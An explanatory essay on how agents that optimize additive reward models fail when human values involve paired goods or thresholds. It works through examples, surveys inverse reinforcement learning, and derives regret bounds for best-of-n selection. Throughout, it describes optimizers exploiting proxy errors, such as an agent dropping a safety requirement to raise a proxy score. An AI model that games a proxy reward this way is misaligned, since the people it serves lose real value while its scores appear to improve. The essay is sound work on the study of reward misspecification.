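# What goes wrong when an AI optimizes an additive reward model but human values are not additive

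## Additive models, non-additive values and the agent that optimizes

An additive reward model scores an outcome by assigning a value to each feature separately and adding up the values. Suppose a household assistant learns such a model from a family's past purchases, which include many left shoes and equally many right shoes. When a shop discounts only left shoes, the assistant spends the clothing budget on thirty of them. The model scores this purchase highly because it assigns a left shoe the same value with or without a matching right shoe.

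The example is artificial, but it uses a common kind of model. Researchers who build systems that infer what people want have relied on sums of features for more than two decades, mostly because sums are easy to fit and optimize. But a sum over separate items cannot represent goods that matter only together or requirements that have no substitute. Decision analysts have studied since the 1960s when it is legitimate to add up the parts of an outcome, and their definitions are the natural place to start.

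### The additive form and a test for interactions

Let an outcome x have n features, x1 to xn. A utility or reward function u is additive if it has the form

u(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn),

where each f depends on one feature alone. In the linear special case each f is a weight times the feature, so that u(x) = w1x1 + ... + wnxn. The separate functions may also be curved: the tenth left shoe can add less than the first, and the function is still additive. What the form excludes is an interaction term, a part of u that depends on two or more features jointly and that nobody can split into separate contributions.

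For two yes/no features there is a simple test. Take the values of the four possible outcomes and compute

u(1,1) − u(1,0) − u(0,1) + u(0,0).

If u is additive, f1(1), f1(0), f2(1) and f2(0) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero for any f1 and f2. If the features are "has the left shoe" and "has the right shoe", and a pair is worth 1 but a single shoe is worth nothing, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the shoes interact.

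Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give a milder case. Their agent assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither, so the test gives 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. An additive function with 2 for health and 1 for wealth ranks these four outcomes in the same order, so an observer who sees only choices between guaranteed outcomes would notice nothing wrong. The difference appears when the agent chooses between gambles. A gamble that makes all four outcomes equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while a coin toss between "both" and "neither" has 5/2. Any additive function would value the two gambles equally, because each gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth.

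The failure is worse with shoes, because no additive function even ranks the options correctly. If a single shoe is no better than none, f1 and f2 must both be flat, so the function assigns no value to the pair either.

### Paired goods and thresholds

A paired good has value only together with its partner. Economists call such goods perfect complements. Macmillan's *The Curvature of Indifference Curves*, a chapter of a microeconomics textbook, gives the example of a consumer with two left and two right shoes, who gains nothing from a third right shoe. The utility is U = min{aX, bY}, where a and b fix the proportion in which the consumer needs the two goods, such as two chopsticks to one buffet lunch. Perfect substitutes, such as large and small bags of the same tortilla chips, are the opposite extreme. Their utility is U = aX + bY, so the consumer trades one for the other at a constant rate,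 however much of each she already has. Most goods lie between these extremes.

A preference for balance does not always imply an interaction. A person whose utility for left and right shoes is √L + √R would buy equal numbers of each at equal prices, even though this function is additive. Unlike the minimum, min(L, R), it always assigns positive value to a left shoe with no partner.

A threshold is a level of one feature below which the outcome loses its value whatever the other features are. If a shipment of vaccine that must stay cold has warmed too far, for example, no saving in price or delivery time makes up for the damage. An additive model puts a fixed penalty on the warming, which a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh. Making up for a loss on one feature with a gain on another is called compensation, and additive models always allow it. An additive model can also represent a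 jump in a single feature's own function, such as a bonus that patients receive for being over fifty, which is a step in f for age. Such a jump alone is not a threshold in this sense, because a threshold also determines whether the other features count at all, as temperature does for the vaccine.

### When a sum is the right model

Decision analysts call the condition for the additive form "additive independence." A person's preferences satisfy it when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each feature, taken by itself, the same probabilities, so correlations between features make no difference. Fishburn started from indifference between special pairs of gambles and proved that the utility of every outcome can then be written as a sum, without assuming that the functions are smooth or continuous. Bacchus and Grove's healthy and wealthy agent fails the condition because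 it prefers the gamble in which health and wealth come together.

The same agent does satisfy a weaker condition, utility independence: its preferences among gambles on health are the same whether it is wealthy or not. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced that notion and derived the additive function as a special case of more general forms. Bacchus and Grove list the main consequences, citing Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives. If every subset of the features is utility independent of the rest, u must be either a sum or a product of single-feature functions. If this holds only for each single feature, u may still need a constant for every combination of features. People may want more health regardless of their wealth, but it does not follow that the worth of health and the worth of wealth add up.

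Additive independence is most reasonable for features that serve separate ends, as when a traveller would pay about the same to save ten minutes whatever the other merits of the trip. Careful choice of features also helps. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, have designers ask why each objective matters until only fundamental ones remain. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are then replaced by travel time, so the reward does not count the same thing twice. A sum also works as an approximation over a narrow range of outcomes, because smooth functions are close to linear over short distances. In other cases the assumption needs checking. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) notes that interactions between criteria easily violate even preferential independence, the requirement that features on which two options agree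 should not affect the choice between them.

According to *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997), only two trade-off judgments are needed to tell whether a multiplicative model reduces to its additive form, however many features it has. But the test assumes the multiplicative model holds, and someone has to ask the person for those judgments, so an assistant that only watches purchases can't apply it.

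### From observed choices to optimized outcomes

A value learner observes choices, fits a reward function to them, and optimizes that function in new situations. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two steps as a loop. The program shows a person two options, records the answer, then searches its hypothesis space (the set of reward functions it can consider) for the one that best fits all answers so far. In one example, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years; patient B works 30 hours, has no dependents and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life. If the hypothesis space holds only linear functions, the program can learn how much a dependent weighs against a year of waiting, but not that dependents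 weigh more for some patients than for others.

When the data are a person's or an agent's behaviour over time, the fitting step is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out the inverse problem, which starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving to explain why this is useful. Drivers trade off many things, including following distance, speed and lane changes, and Abbeel and Ng doubt that they could write down the right weights, although they drive competently. So they assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features and let an algorithm learn from demonstrations.

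Abbeel and Ng's method relies on the reward being a weighted sum of features. If it is, the value of any way of driving depends only on its expected totals of each feature, discounted over time. A learner that closely matches the expert's totals must then come close to the expert's performance, even if it never finds the expert's weights. Without linearity the argument fails. A shop that sends every customer a single shoe, left or right by coin toss, has the same expected totals as a shop that sends half its customers a pair and the other half nothing, but only the second shop gives any customer a pair. Abbeel and Ng also cover rewards that are not exactly linear. They show that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error of the best linear fit over all states, including states that no demonstration visited.

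The fitting step also needs a behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how choices follow from the reward function. The simplest assumption is that people always choose what is best for them. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is often unrealistic, because people make mistakes and have limited information. A common alternative is noisily rational, or Boltzmann, choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × value) and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options one unit of value apart, the person takes the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines this rule with a linear reward in its account of the classic method, so the model describes a person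 using only a list of weights and a single β.

Even with a correct behavioural model, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The family's purchases are an extreme example. When the number of left shoes L equals the number of right shoes R, (L + R)/2 equals the minimum of L and R, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two reward functions.

The difference appears when the agent optimizes. Regret is the true value of the best available outcome minus the true value of the outcome the agent picks. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use a worst-case version for a program that does not yet know the true utility. For each outcome, the program computes the largest regret under any utility function consistent with the user's answers so far, and it recommends the outcome with the smallest result. How well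 this protects the user depends on which utility functions the program considers. If all of them are additive, a basket of unmatched shoes may have low regret under every one.

Optimization pressure is how far the agent's search moves outcomes away from those in the data. One measure is the number of candidates the agent selects from. An assistant that chooses among five baskets much like last month's applies little pressure, and its additive model may serve the family well for years. If it uses the same model to search every combination a wholesaler sells, it applies much more pressure, and its regret can be far larger. A model's accuracy on past choices is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do when it searches far beyond them.

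### Three errors that are easy to confuse

A learned reward function can be wrong because it omits a feature, because it omits an interaction between features it includes, or because the behavioural model is wrong. The kidney comparisons can illustrate all three.

If a participant cares about a patient's past misconduct but the profiles do not mention it, a feature is missing, and no function of the listed features can recover what the participant wants. Skalse and Abate cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can lead to behaviour that is arbitrarily bad by the full reward.

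Now suppose the profiles list everything the participant uses, including age and dependents, but the participant gives dependents more weight when the patient is young. Keswani and colleagues use this example of an interaction. An additive model cannot make the weight on dependents vary with age, even though the profiles include both. Missing features and missing interactions are both structural misspecification, meaning that the true reward function lies outside the hypothesis space. More answers from the participant fix neither problem, though they may lead the learner to the best function in that space.

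The behavioural model can be wrong even when the true reward function is in the hypothesis space. Keswani and colleagues describe a kidney study in which participants faced some comparisons repeatedly. On certain of these comparisons, participants departed from their own majority choice 10 to 18% of the time. A learner that assumes error-free answers will treat such mistakes as real preferences. Skalse and Abate mention subtler mismatches. Most methods assume that people discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk, but behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically and often care about risk.

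In practice these errors can be hard to tell apart. When a person's choices follow from an interaction, an additive learner with Boltzmann choice may lower its estimate of β, which treats the effect of the person's values as random error. A designer can also treat a missing interaction as a missing feature by adding "number of complete pairs" to the list, after which a linear model handles shoes correctly. Whether a reward is additive therefore depends on the features used to describe the outcomes.

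### Why designers use additive models anyway

The main reason is the number of quantities to learn. With n yes/no features, a linear model has n weights. Terms for every pair of features add n(n − 1)/2 more, and a function with no structure needs a separate value for each of the 2^n outcomes. For n = 20, that means 20 weights, 190 pairwise terms and 1,048,576 outcomes. A person who rated one outcome every ten seconds without a break would need about four months to rate them all.

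Additive utilities also make elicitation easier for the person answering the questions. Braziunas and Boutilier note that people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at once. With an additive utility they rarely have to, because an interviewer can ask about each attribute separately and then combine the scales by asking about at most 2n complete outcomes for n attributes, each differing from a reference outcome in one attribute. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes additive independence as a common assumption in practice.

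Machine learning researchers have further reasons to use additive models. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a majority of methods assume a weighted linear combination of features, and that nonlinear rewards can take any shape, which may make the search very large. Shi and Knox defend the linear form because it is easier to compute and interpret, and because their procedure for fitting weights depends on it. In that procedure, each answer from a person cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane, and the number of questions grows only as n log κ, where κ increases with the precision the designer wants and the number of features.

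This last argument is weaker against interactions than it looks. A product of two features is itself a feature, and a model that includes all 190 products for n = 20 is still linear in its 210 weights, so the same geometry applies. But it needs more than ten times as many questions, unless the designer already knows which few pairs matter. Braziunas and Boutilier study a compromise that goes back to Fishburn, generalized additive independence, in which u is a sum over small and possibly overlapping groups of attributes. Left and right shoes would share a group and everything else could stay separate, but someone has to choose the groups first.

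The linear form remains the usual starting point. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes it as standard in reinforcement learning from human preferences and as a tractable baseline. Language model training uses a similar sum when the reward adds up a judge's verdicts on a list of written criteria. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on robots that ask people about their preferences, uses a linear reward and totals each feature over the robot's whole path. Such a reward is additive over time as well as over features, so it cannot account for two events both happening unless some feature of a single moment records that they did.

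Shi and Knox follow Ng and Russell in relying on the features to capture nonlinearity, which is sound as long as the right features are included. Researchers have tried to automate the construction of those features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a 2010 method by Levine and colleagues that builds logical conjunctions of simple features, which is close to what is needed to represent the value of a pair of shoes. That method still needed hand-made integer features and did not suit continuous states. Later researchers mostly went back to specifying features by hand or used deep networks to learn them.

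## Worked examples of split pairs and missed thresholds

With small constructed examples, we can calculate exactly how much value is lost when a reward model omits an interaction. These examples can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often, because whoever builds them chooses the numbers.

### A budget for shoes

Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 10 to a household and an unpaired shoe is worth nothing. Left shoes cost $2, right shoes cost $4, and the assistant has $60. A pair costs $6, so the best plan is to buy ten pairs, worth 100 in total.

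The household has always bought equal numbers of left and right shoes, so a model that assigns a value of 5 to every shoe fits its purchases perfectly. The model assigns 150 to a basket of thirty left shoes, which costs $60. An assistant that maximizes the model's value buys that basket, and the household gets nothing it can wear, so the regret is 100, the entire value of the best plan.

The budget can also be split anywhere between these two plans. Ten pairs cost $20 for left shoes and $40 for right shoes. Moving a share t of the $40 to left shoes gives 10(1 − t) right shoes and 10 + 20t left shoes, or 20 + 10t shoes in all. The model predicts a value of 5 × (20 + 10t) = 100 + 50t. The true value is 100(1 − t), because the number of right shoes limits the number of pairs.

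| Share t moved | Left shoes | Right shoes | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 9 | 105 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 125 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 150 | 0 |

The predicted value rises and the true value falls from the first dollar moved. The household's own plan was already the best one, so any change could only lower the true value. Someone who monitored only the predicted value would see steady improvement.

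### Why a linear plan ends at a corner

In a linear model, every dollar spent on the same good adds the same amount to the prediction. A dollar buys half a left shoe, which adds 2.50, or a quarter of a right shoe, which adds 1.25. Moving a dollar from rights to lefts therefore raises the prediction by 1.25, however many dollars have already moved, so the prediction is highest when the whole budget goes to lefts. Economists call this a corner solution. With more goods, the whole budget goes to the one with the highest weight per dollar.

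The true value has no such constant rate. At ten pairs, moving a dollar from rights to lefts loses a quarter of a pair, worth 2.50, and moving a dollar from lefts to rights loses half a pair, worth 5.

The failure does not depend on the weights being equal. Any two weights that sum to 10 fit the household's purchases, and the split between them only determines whether the assistant buys all left shoes or all right shoes. With weights of 3.34 for a left shoe and 6.66 for a right one, thirty lefts score 100.2, ten pairs score 100 and fifteen rights score 99.9, so the assistant buys lefts. If the weights change by a hundredth, to 3.33 and 6.67, fifteen rights score 100.05 and thirty lefts score 99.9, so it buys rights. A small change in either price can also switch which shoe it buys. The assistant gives up a true value of 100 for a predicted gain of 0.2 in the first case and 0.05 in the second,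 and more precise weights would not help.

Adding diminishing returns to the model reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If the model's value is √L + √R, the highest-scoring basket within the budget is twenty lefts and five rights. The household gets five pairs, worth 50, half of what it could have had. Diminishing returns make a mix score higher, but the proportions of the mix depend on the prices, and a person needs equal numbers of left and right shoes at any price.

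Something similar happens when a reward omits a feature altogether. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse an agent with limited resources that maximizes a proxy for the true value, where the proxy ignores some of the attributes people care about. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final outcome, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. In the shoe budget, right shoes do count, with the same weight as left shoes, but the assistant still buys none because the same money adds more to the prediction when spent on left shoes. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls a proxy that ignores some features a "subset proxy" and distinguishes it from one with a simpler functional form than the true value, such as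 the additive model of shoes.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that respond to every attribute. In one of its settings, the agent's value function increases in each attribute that people care about but may trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. Such an agent ends on the frontier, the set of outcomes where one attribute can rise only if another falls. The paper proves that for each point on the frontier, including the one people like least, some value function of this kind leads the agent there. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction from them.

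The theorem requires that more of any attribute is always better, but an unmatched shoe adds no value. Adding 0.01 to the true value for every shoe, matched or not, satisfies the condition, and thirty lefts are then worth 0.3 against 100.2 for ten pairs. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. For linear models on a simple budget, failure is harder to avoid, because every choice of positive weights except one exact ratio leads to an end of the budget line, where the household has no pairs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of language model training, describes a related pattern in which a summed reward improved the terms that were easier to improve while accuracy fell.

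### A good fit and a worthless choice

An additive model can fail even when the data contain every combination of features and the model fits them well. The household example doesn't show this, because the purchases included no unmatched shoes and that gap might explain the failure.

Consider second-hand camping kits that may contain a stove, a gas canister, a torch and a battery. A stove with gas is worth 1, a torch with a battery is worth 1, and any item without its partner is worth nothing. Stoves and torches are each present in 85% of kits, canisters and batteries in 95%, all independently of one another. If each item is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the true value of a kit is

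stove × gas + torch × battery.

Product terms like these are a standard way to write an interaction. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), a paper on consumers who discover their own tastes, adds product terms to a linear utility, with a positive coefficient for complements and a negative one for substitutes. The utility for the camping kits has only product terms, so no item has value on its own.

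Now fit the best additive model by least squares. A stove raises a kit's value by 1 if there is gas and by 0 otherwise, and 95% of kits have gas, so the stove gets a weight of 0.95. By the same reasoning the canister gets 0.85, the frequency of stoves. Each item's weight is its partner's frequency. The best fit for one pair is

0.95 × stove + 0.85 × gas − 0.8075,

where the constant is 0.85 × 0.95. The error that remains is (stove − 0.85) × (gas − 0.95), which is large only when both items are missing. Its variance is 0.1275 × 0.0475, or about 0.0061, while the variance of the pair's true value is 0.8075 × 0.1925, or about 0.1554. The error is therefore about 4% of the variance, and the additive model explains the other 96%. The same holds for the torch and battery, and hence for the whole kit.

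A hiker with room for only two items asks an agent with this model to choose them. The stove and the torch have the highest weights, 0.95 each, so the agent packs both. Together they are worth 0, because the stove has no gas and the torch has no battery. A stove with gas would have been worth 1, but the weights of those two items sum to 1.80, compared with 1.90 for the stove and the torch. This error is systematic, because the model gives higher weights to items whose partners are more common, and these are the rarer items in each pair.

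The derivation is simpler when every item has the same frequency p. The error for one pair is then (x − p)(y − p), where x and y are its two items, and its variance is p²(1 − p)². The variance of the true value xy is p²(1 − p²), which equals p²(1 − p)(1 + p). Dividing the first variance by the second leaves an unexplained share of (1 − p)/(1 + p), so the explained share is

R² = 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + p) = 2p/(1 + p).

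The true value consists entirely of interactions in every case, yet the additive model explains 67% of the variance at p = 0.5, about 95% at p = 0.9, and more than 99% at p = 0.99. The fit improves as unmatched items become rare, so the data also contain fewer examples of the failure. When the frequencies are equal, all four weights are equal, and an agent that breaks ties at random picks a working pair one time in three.

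With the original frequencies, about 65% of kits contain all four items and fewer than 5% contain exactly two. Only about one kit in 550 contains just a stove and a torch. R² weights kits by how often they occur, so the one comparison that matters to the hiker barely affects it.

Geneticists have long argued over the same problem. They divide the variation in a trait such as height into an additive part and parts due to interactions. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that the additive part typically accounts for over half, and often close to 100%, of the genetic variance, even though known gene networks imply that interactions are important. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, explain that this is poor evidence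 that genes act additively, because the standard method assigns as much variance as possible to the additive part and calls the remainder interaction. Traits that depend entirely on interacting genes can therefore still show a large additive part and a small interaction part.

Huang and Mackay then reversed the order. They paired genetic markers at random and fitted a model of interactions to data on human height. The model was estimated to explain a substantial share of the variation, even more than the additive model. This doesn't prove that additive effects are unimportant, so by the same reasoning, a large additive share doesn't prove that interactions are unimportant.

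*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing a proxy may not maximize the target, even if the two are positively correlated in a reference distribution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-point example for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgments. In the example, the reward appears predictive in the training data, but optimizing it lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs.

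### A threshold outside the data

A workshop has ten units of effort to divide between safety and production. Each unit of effort put into production yields 3 units of output. A plan's value equals its output if safety gets at least 3 units of effort, and is zero otherwise. The best plan puts exactly 3 units into safety and 7 into production, for a value of 21.

Suppose the workshop's managers have always put between 3 and 6 units into safety. In every record the value equals the output, so an additive model with a weight of 1 on output and 0 on safety fits the records with no error. An agent that optimizes this model moves all ten units to production, predicts a value of 30 but gets 0.

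A richer model would not necessarily do better with these data. A threshold at 3, a threshold at 1 and no threshold fit the records equally well, so no learner can infer from them whether there is a threshold or where it lies. Unlike the additive learner with the weights above, a learner whose hypotheses include thresholds could at least represent this uncertainty. A cautious designer could then have it ask someone before cutting safety below 3.

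More varied data can change the error without removing it. Suppose the records contain one allocation for each whole number of safety units from 0 to 6, with values of 0, 0, 0, 21, 18, 15 and 12. Since the workshop always uses all ten units, the number of safety units determines output, and a linear model is a straight line in that number. The best-fitting line slopes upward by 3 per unit because the three worthless records are all at the low end. The agent now puts all ten units into safety instead of output, predicts a value of about 30, and produces nothing, which is as bad as the earlier result.

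A designer who knows about the threshold can improve an additive model by giving safety its own step function, such as a penalty of 25 whenever safety gets less than 3 units of effort. At 3 units of output per unit of effort, zero safety then scores 30 − 25 = 5 and the best plan scores 21, so the agent chooses correctly. But the penalty is fixed, so if a new machine raises output to 10 per unit of effort, zero safety scores 100 − 25 = 75 and the best plan scores 70. The agent then drops safety and gets a true value of 0 instead of 70.

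The designer can raise the penalty. In this workshop, a penalty of K holds as long as output per unit of effort stays below K/3, so a penalty of 1,000 would hold up to about 333. The workshop may never get close to that rate, in which case the additive model would work as well as a true threshold. But to set the penalty, the designer has to estimate how much output the agent could ever gain, including by means that nobody has tried yet.

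### Two rewards added together

Sums also arise when a designer learns two rewards from different sources and adds them. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give a toy problem with one decision. The agent must move from a starting state to s2, s3 or s4 and stay there permanently. Each state has three features. The first reward, with weights [1, 0, 0], counts only the first feature, and the second, with weights [0, 1, 0], counts only the second feature. The agent goes to s2 if it maximizes the first reward and to s3 if it maximizes the second. In both states the third feature is 1. If it maximizes the sum, it goes to s4, where the third feature is 0.

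The agent picks s4 because it has the highest total of the first two features, even though s2 is best on the first and s3 on the second. A family choosing a hotel could run into the same problem if one member cares about the pool and another about the restaurant. The hotel with the best pool and the hotel with the best restaurant both have a wheelchair ramp. A third hotel has no ramp, but its pool and restaurant are both fairly good, so it has the highest total when the two ratings are added.

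Averaging the rewards instead of adding them doesn't change which state is best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that if two rewards already lead to the same behaviour, every weighted average of them does too. Another behaviour could score higher on the average only by scoring higher on at least one of the rewards, and the shared behaviour is already best for both. This guarantee doesn't cover the toy problem, because its two rewards lead to behaviours that agree on only one feature.

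This failure doesn't require any interaction between features. Both rewards are linear and neither gives the third feature any weight, so the case is closer to a missing feature than to split shoes. The state s4 is a mistake only if people want the third feature. The agreement between s2 and s3 is some evidence that they do, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that two rewards can also agree on something undesirable.

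They also tested the sum in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become dough and dough can become either cake or avocado toast. One reward gave 1 for toast only, and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake only. Since either reward might be right, the desired behaviour was to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. The agent with the summed reward made toast every time, even when cake was worth 0.7, because the larger weight determined the whole outcome, as it did with the shoes.

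### When the additive model does no harm

An agent can split a pair only if it can trade one item for the other. If the shop sells shoes only in boxed pairs at $6, an assistant using a reward model that assigns 5 to each shoe buys ten boxes, which is the best plan. A stock limit also helps. If the shop has only twelve left shoes, the assistant buys all of them and spends the remaining $36 on nine right shoes, so the household gets nine pairs, worth 90.

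Sometimes the corner solution also maximizes the true value. In one of Neth's examples, the agent can choose any x and y that total at most 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Setting y to 5 and x to 0 maximizes both the proxy and the true value.

The shape of the limits also affects how much value is lost. Another of Neth's examples limits 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, so each additional unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before. If the true value is x + y, the best point has both features at about 3.32. An agent that mistakenly gives y double weight moves only to about x = 2.74 and y = 3.74, and loses less than 3% of the true value. If x and y were paired, so that only the smaller one counted, the same error would lose about 18%. Even then the agent keeps most of the value, because the doubling stops it from giving up all of x to get more y.

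An additive model is nearly correct for close substitutes when the amounts are small. Let each cup of tea or coffee be worth 1, and add an interaction term of 0.01 × tea × coffee for a slight taste for variety. With ten cups to choose, the best mix is an even split worth 10.25, while ten cups of tea are worth 10, so ignoring the interaction loses at most 2.4% of the value. With a thousand cups, the even split is worth 3,500 and a thousand cups of tea only 1,000, because the interaction grows with the product of the two amounts.

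Even a serious interaction does no harm if the agent has no reason to choose the outcome where it occurs. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both go straight, 0.7 if only train 2 turns, 0.4 if only train 1 turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An additive model that matches the three safe outcomes would predict 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the crash. The prediction is too high, but the crash still ranks last, so the agent sends both trains straight. If each turn saved time, so that people valued both going straight at 0.5 and either turn alone at 0.7, the same calculation would give 0.9 for the crash, and the agent would choose it.

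A model that omits a real interaction can outperform one that includes it. *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* (2026) reports simulations in which treating one person also affects others in a network. In one setting, the true reward included an interaction between a person's own treatment and the spillover from others, but the learner's model omitted it. Over 2,000 rounds, this learner had between a sixth and a quarter as much cumulative regret as a method that could represent every combination of treatments. A fully general model has far more weights to learn. The learner also kept observing the results of its choices, unlike an assistant that fits a model once and then optimizes it.

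Most of the failures above disappear if the agent chooses among outcomes like those in the data. A workshop agent that must keep safety between 3 and 6 units picks 3 and gets 21, the true optimum, using the same model that otherwise led it to 0. A hiker with room for three items instead of two always gets exactly one working pair, whichever item stays behind. In genetics, additive variance determines how fast a population responds to selection in the short term, which is one reason breeders find it useful whatever the underlying gene action.

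Staying close to the data protects against errors in unfamiliar outcomes, but not against errors in common ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with an exact model of five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. With the first proxy, which overrates rare, low-quality outputs, a flexible optimizer raised the true reward to about 0.67 and then drove it down to about 0.40, while a restricted optimizer could not concentrate entirely on the most overrated output. With the second, which overrates an output that was common from the start, even the restricted optimizer reached a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of about 0.04 at its largest budget.

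## How much harm a small reward error can do under optimization

Constructed examples show that a reward model can fail badly, but a designer usually wants to know how much value the agent could lose for a given size of error. That depends on whether the error is small at every outcome the agent can choose or only on average over the data.

### A small error at every outcome

Let u(x) be the true value of an outcome and û(x) the model's prediction, and suppose the two differ by at most e at every available outcome. Let x* be the outcome with the highest true value, and x̂ the outcome with the highest prediction, which the agent picks. Then

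u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − e ≥ û(x*) − e ≥ u(x*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no outcome has a higher prediction than x̂. The regret is therefore at most 2e. If every prediction is within 0.01 of the true value, the agent loses at most 0.02, however many outcomes it searches.

An additive model can't satisfy this condition with a small e when the interactions are large. The four-outcome test for an interaction gives 1 for a pair of shoes worth 1, but 0 for any additive model. The model's errors at the four outcomes have to account for this difference, so at least one error must be 1/4 or more, whatever weights the model uses.

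For the camping kits, the smallest possible error is larger. The true values of "stove and gas" and "torch and battery" sum to 2, while those of "stove and torch" and "gas and battery" sum to 0. Any additive model gives both pairs of kits the same total, because each pair contains every item once. The model must therefore be off by at least 1/2 on at least one of these four kits. A model with a weight of 1/2 on each item and a constant of −1/2 achieves this minimum. It scores every two-item kit at 1/2, so the hiker's agent must break a tie. The bound limits the regret to 1, and the hiker loses that much if the agent picks the stove and torch.

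### A small error on average

Designers rarely know a reward model's largest error. They usually measure its average error on outcomes like those in the data. But an agent that searches for outcomes with high predicted reward may find ones where the error is far above average.

In best-of-n selection, the agent draws n outcomes at random from the same distribution as the data and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Language model developers use this method when they generate n answers to a question and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The agent can pick an outcome only if it appears among the n draws, and an outcome that a single draw produces with probability p appears with probability at most np. Best-of-n therefore multiplies each outcome's probability by at most n. If the average size of the error over the data is e, the average size of the error at the agent's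 pick is at most ne.

The same limit applies to the error at the outcome that someone who knew the true values would pick from the n draws. The agent's regret against that choice is at most the sum of the errors at the two picks, so on average it is at most 2ne. This bound can be halved to ne, because when the two picks differ, they are separate draws, and their errors together can't exceed the total error of all n draws, which averages ne.

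With e = 0.01, the 2ne bound is 0.08 at n = 4 and 20 at n = 1,000. If true values run from 0 to 1, a bound of 20 guarantees nothing. The bound only limits the maximum harm, and two models with the same average error can do very different amounts of harm within it. Suppose two models each correctly value 99% of outcomes at 0.99. The first predicts 1 for its remaining 1%, which are worthless, while the second predicts 0 for its remaining 1%, which are worth 1. Both have an average error of 0.01.

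| n | Ceiling 2ne | Regret when the model overrates worthless outcomes | Regret when the model underrates the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Optimization leads the agent to options where the first model is wrong, but away from those where the second is wrong. At n = 4, the first model's regret is close to the tighter upper bound of 0.04, so no general bound could be much lower for that n.

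A designer who knows e can also use the bound to decide how much to search. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random draw is worth 0.5 on average and the true best of n draws is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The agent's guaranteed average improvement over a random draw is therefore n/(n + 1) − 0.5 − ne. With e = 0.01, this is 0.26 at n = 4, peaks at 0.31 at n = 9, and disappears at n = 48. More search may still help beyond that point, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

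The ceiling grows more slowly if we require a small root-mean-square error, which penalizes rare large errors more heavily. The factor by which best-of-n changes an outcome's probability averages 1 over the data and never exceeds n, so its square averages at most n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regret is then at most 2√n times the root-mean-square error. For an error of 0.01, that is 0.04 at n = 4 and about 0.63 at n = 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses a similar analysis for language models and shows that the best reward any selection method can achieve depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on how well the original model covers high-quality answers. Best-of-n can fall short of this optimum and gets worse as n grows. The paper proposes a method that penalizes large departures from the original distribution and does not get worse with more computation.

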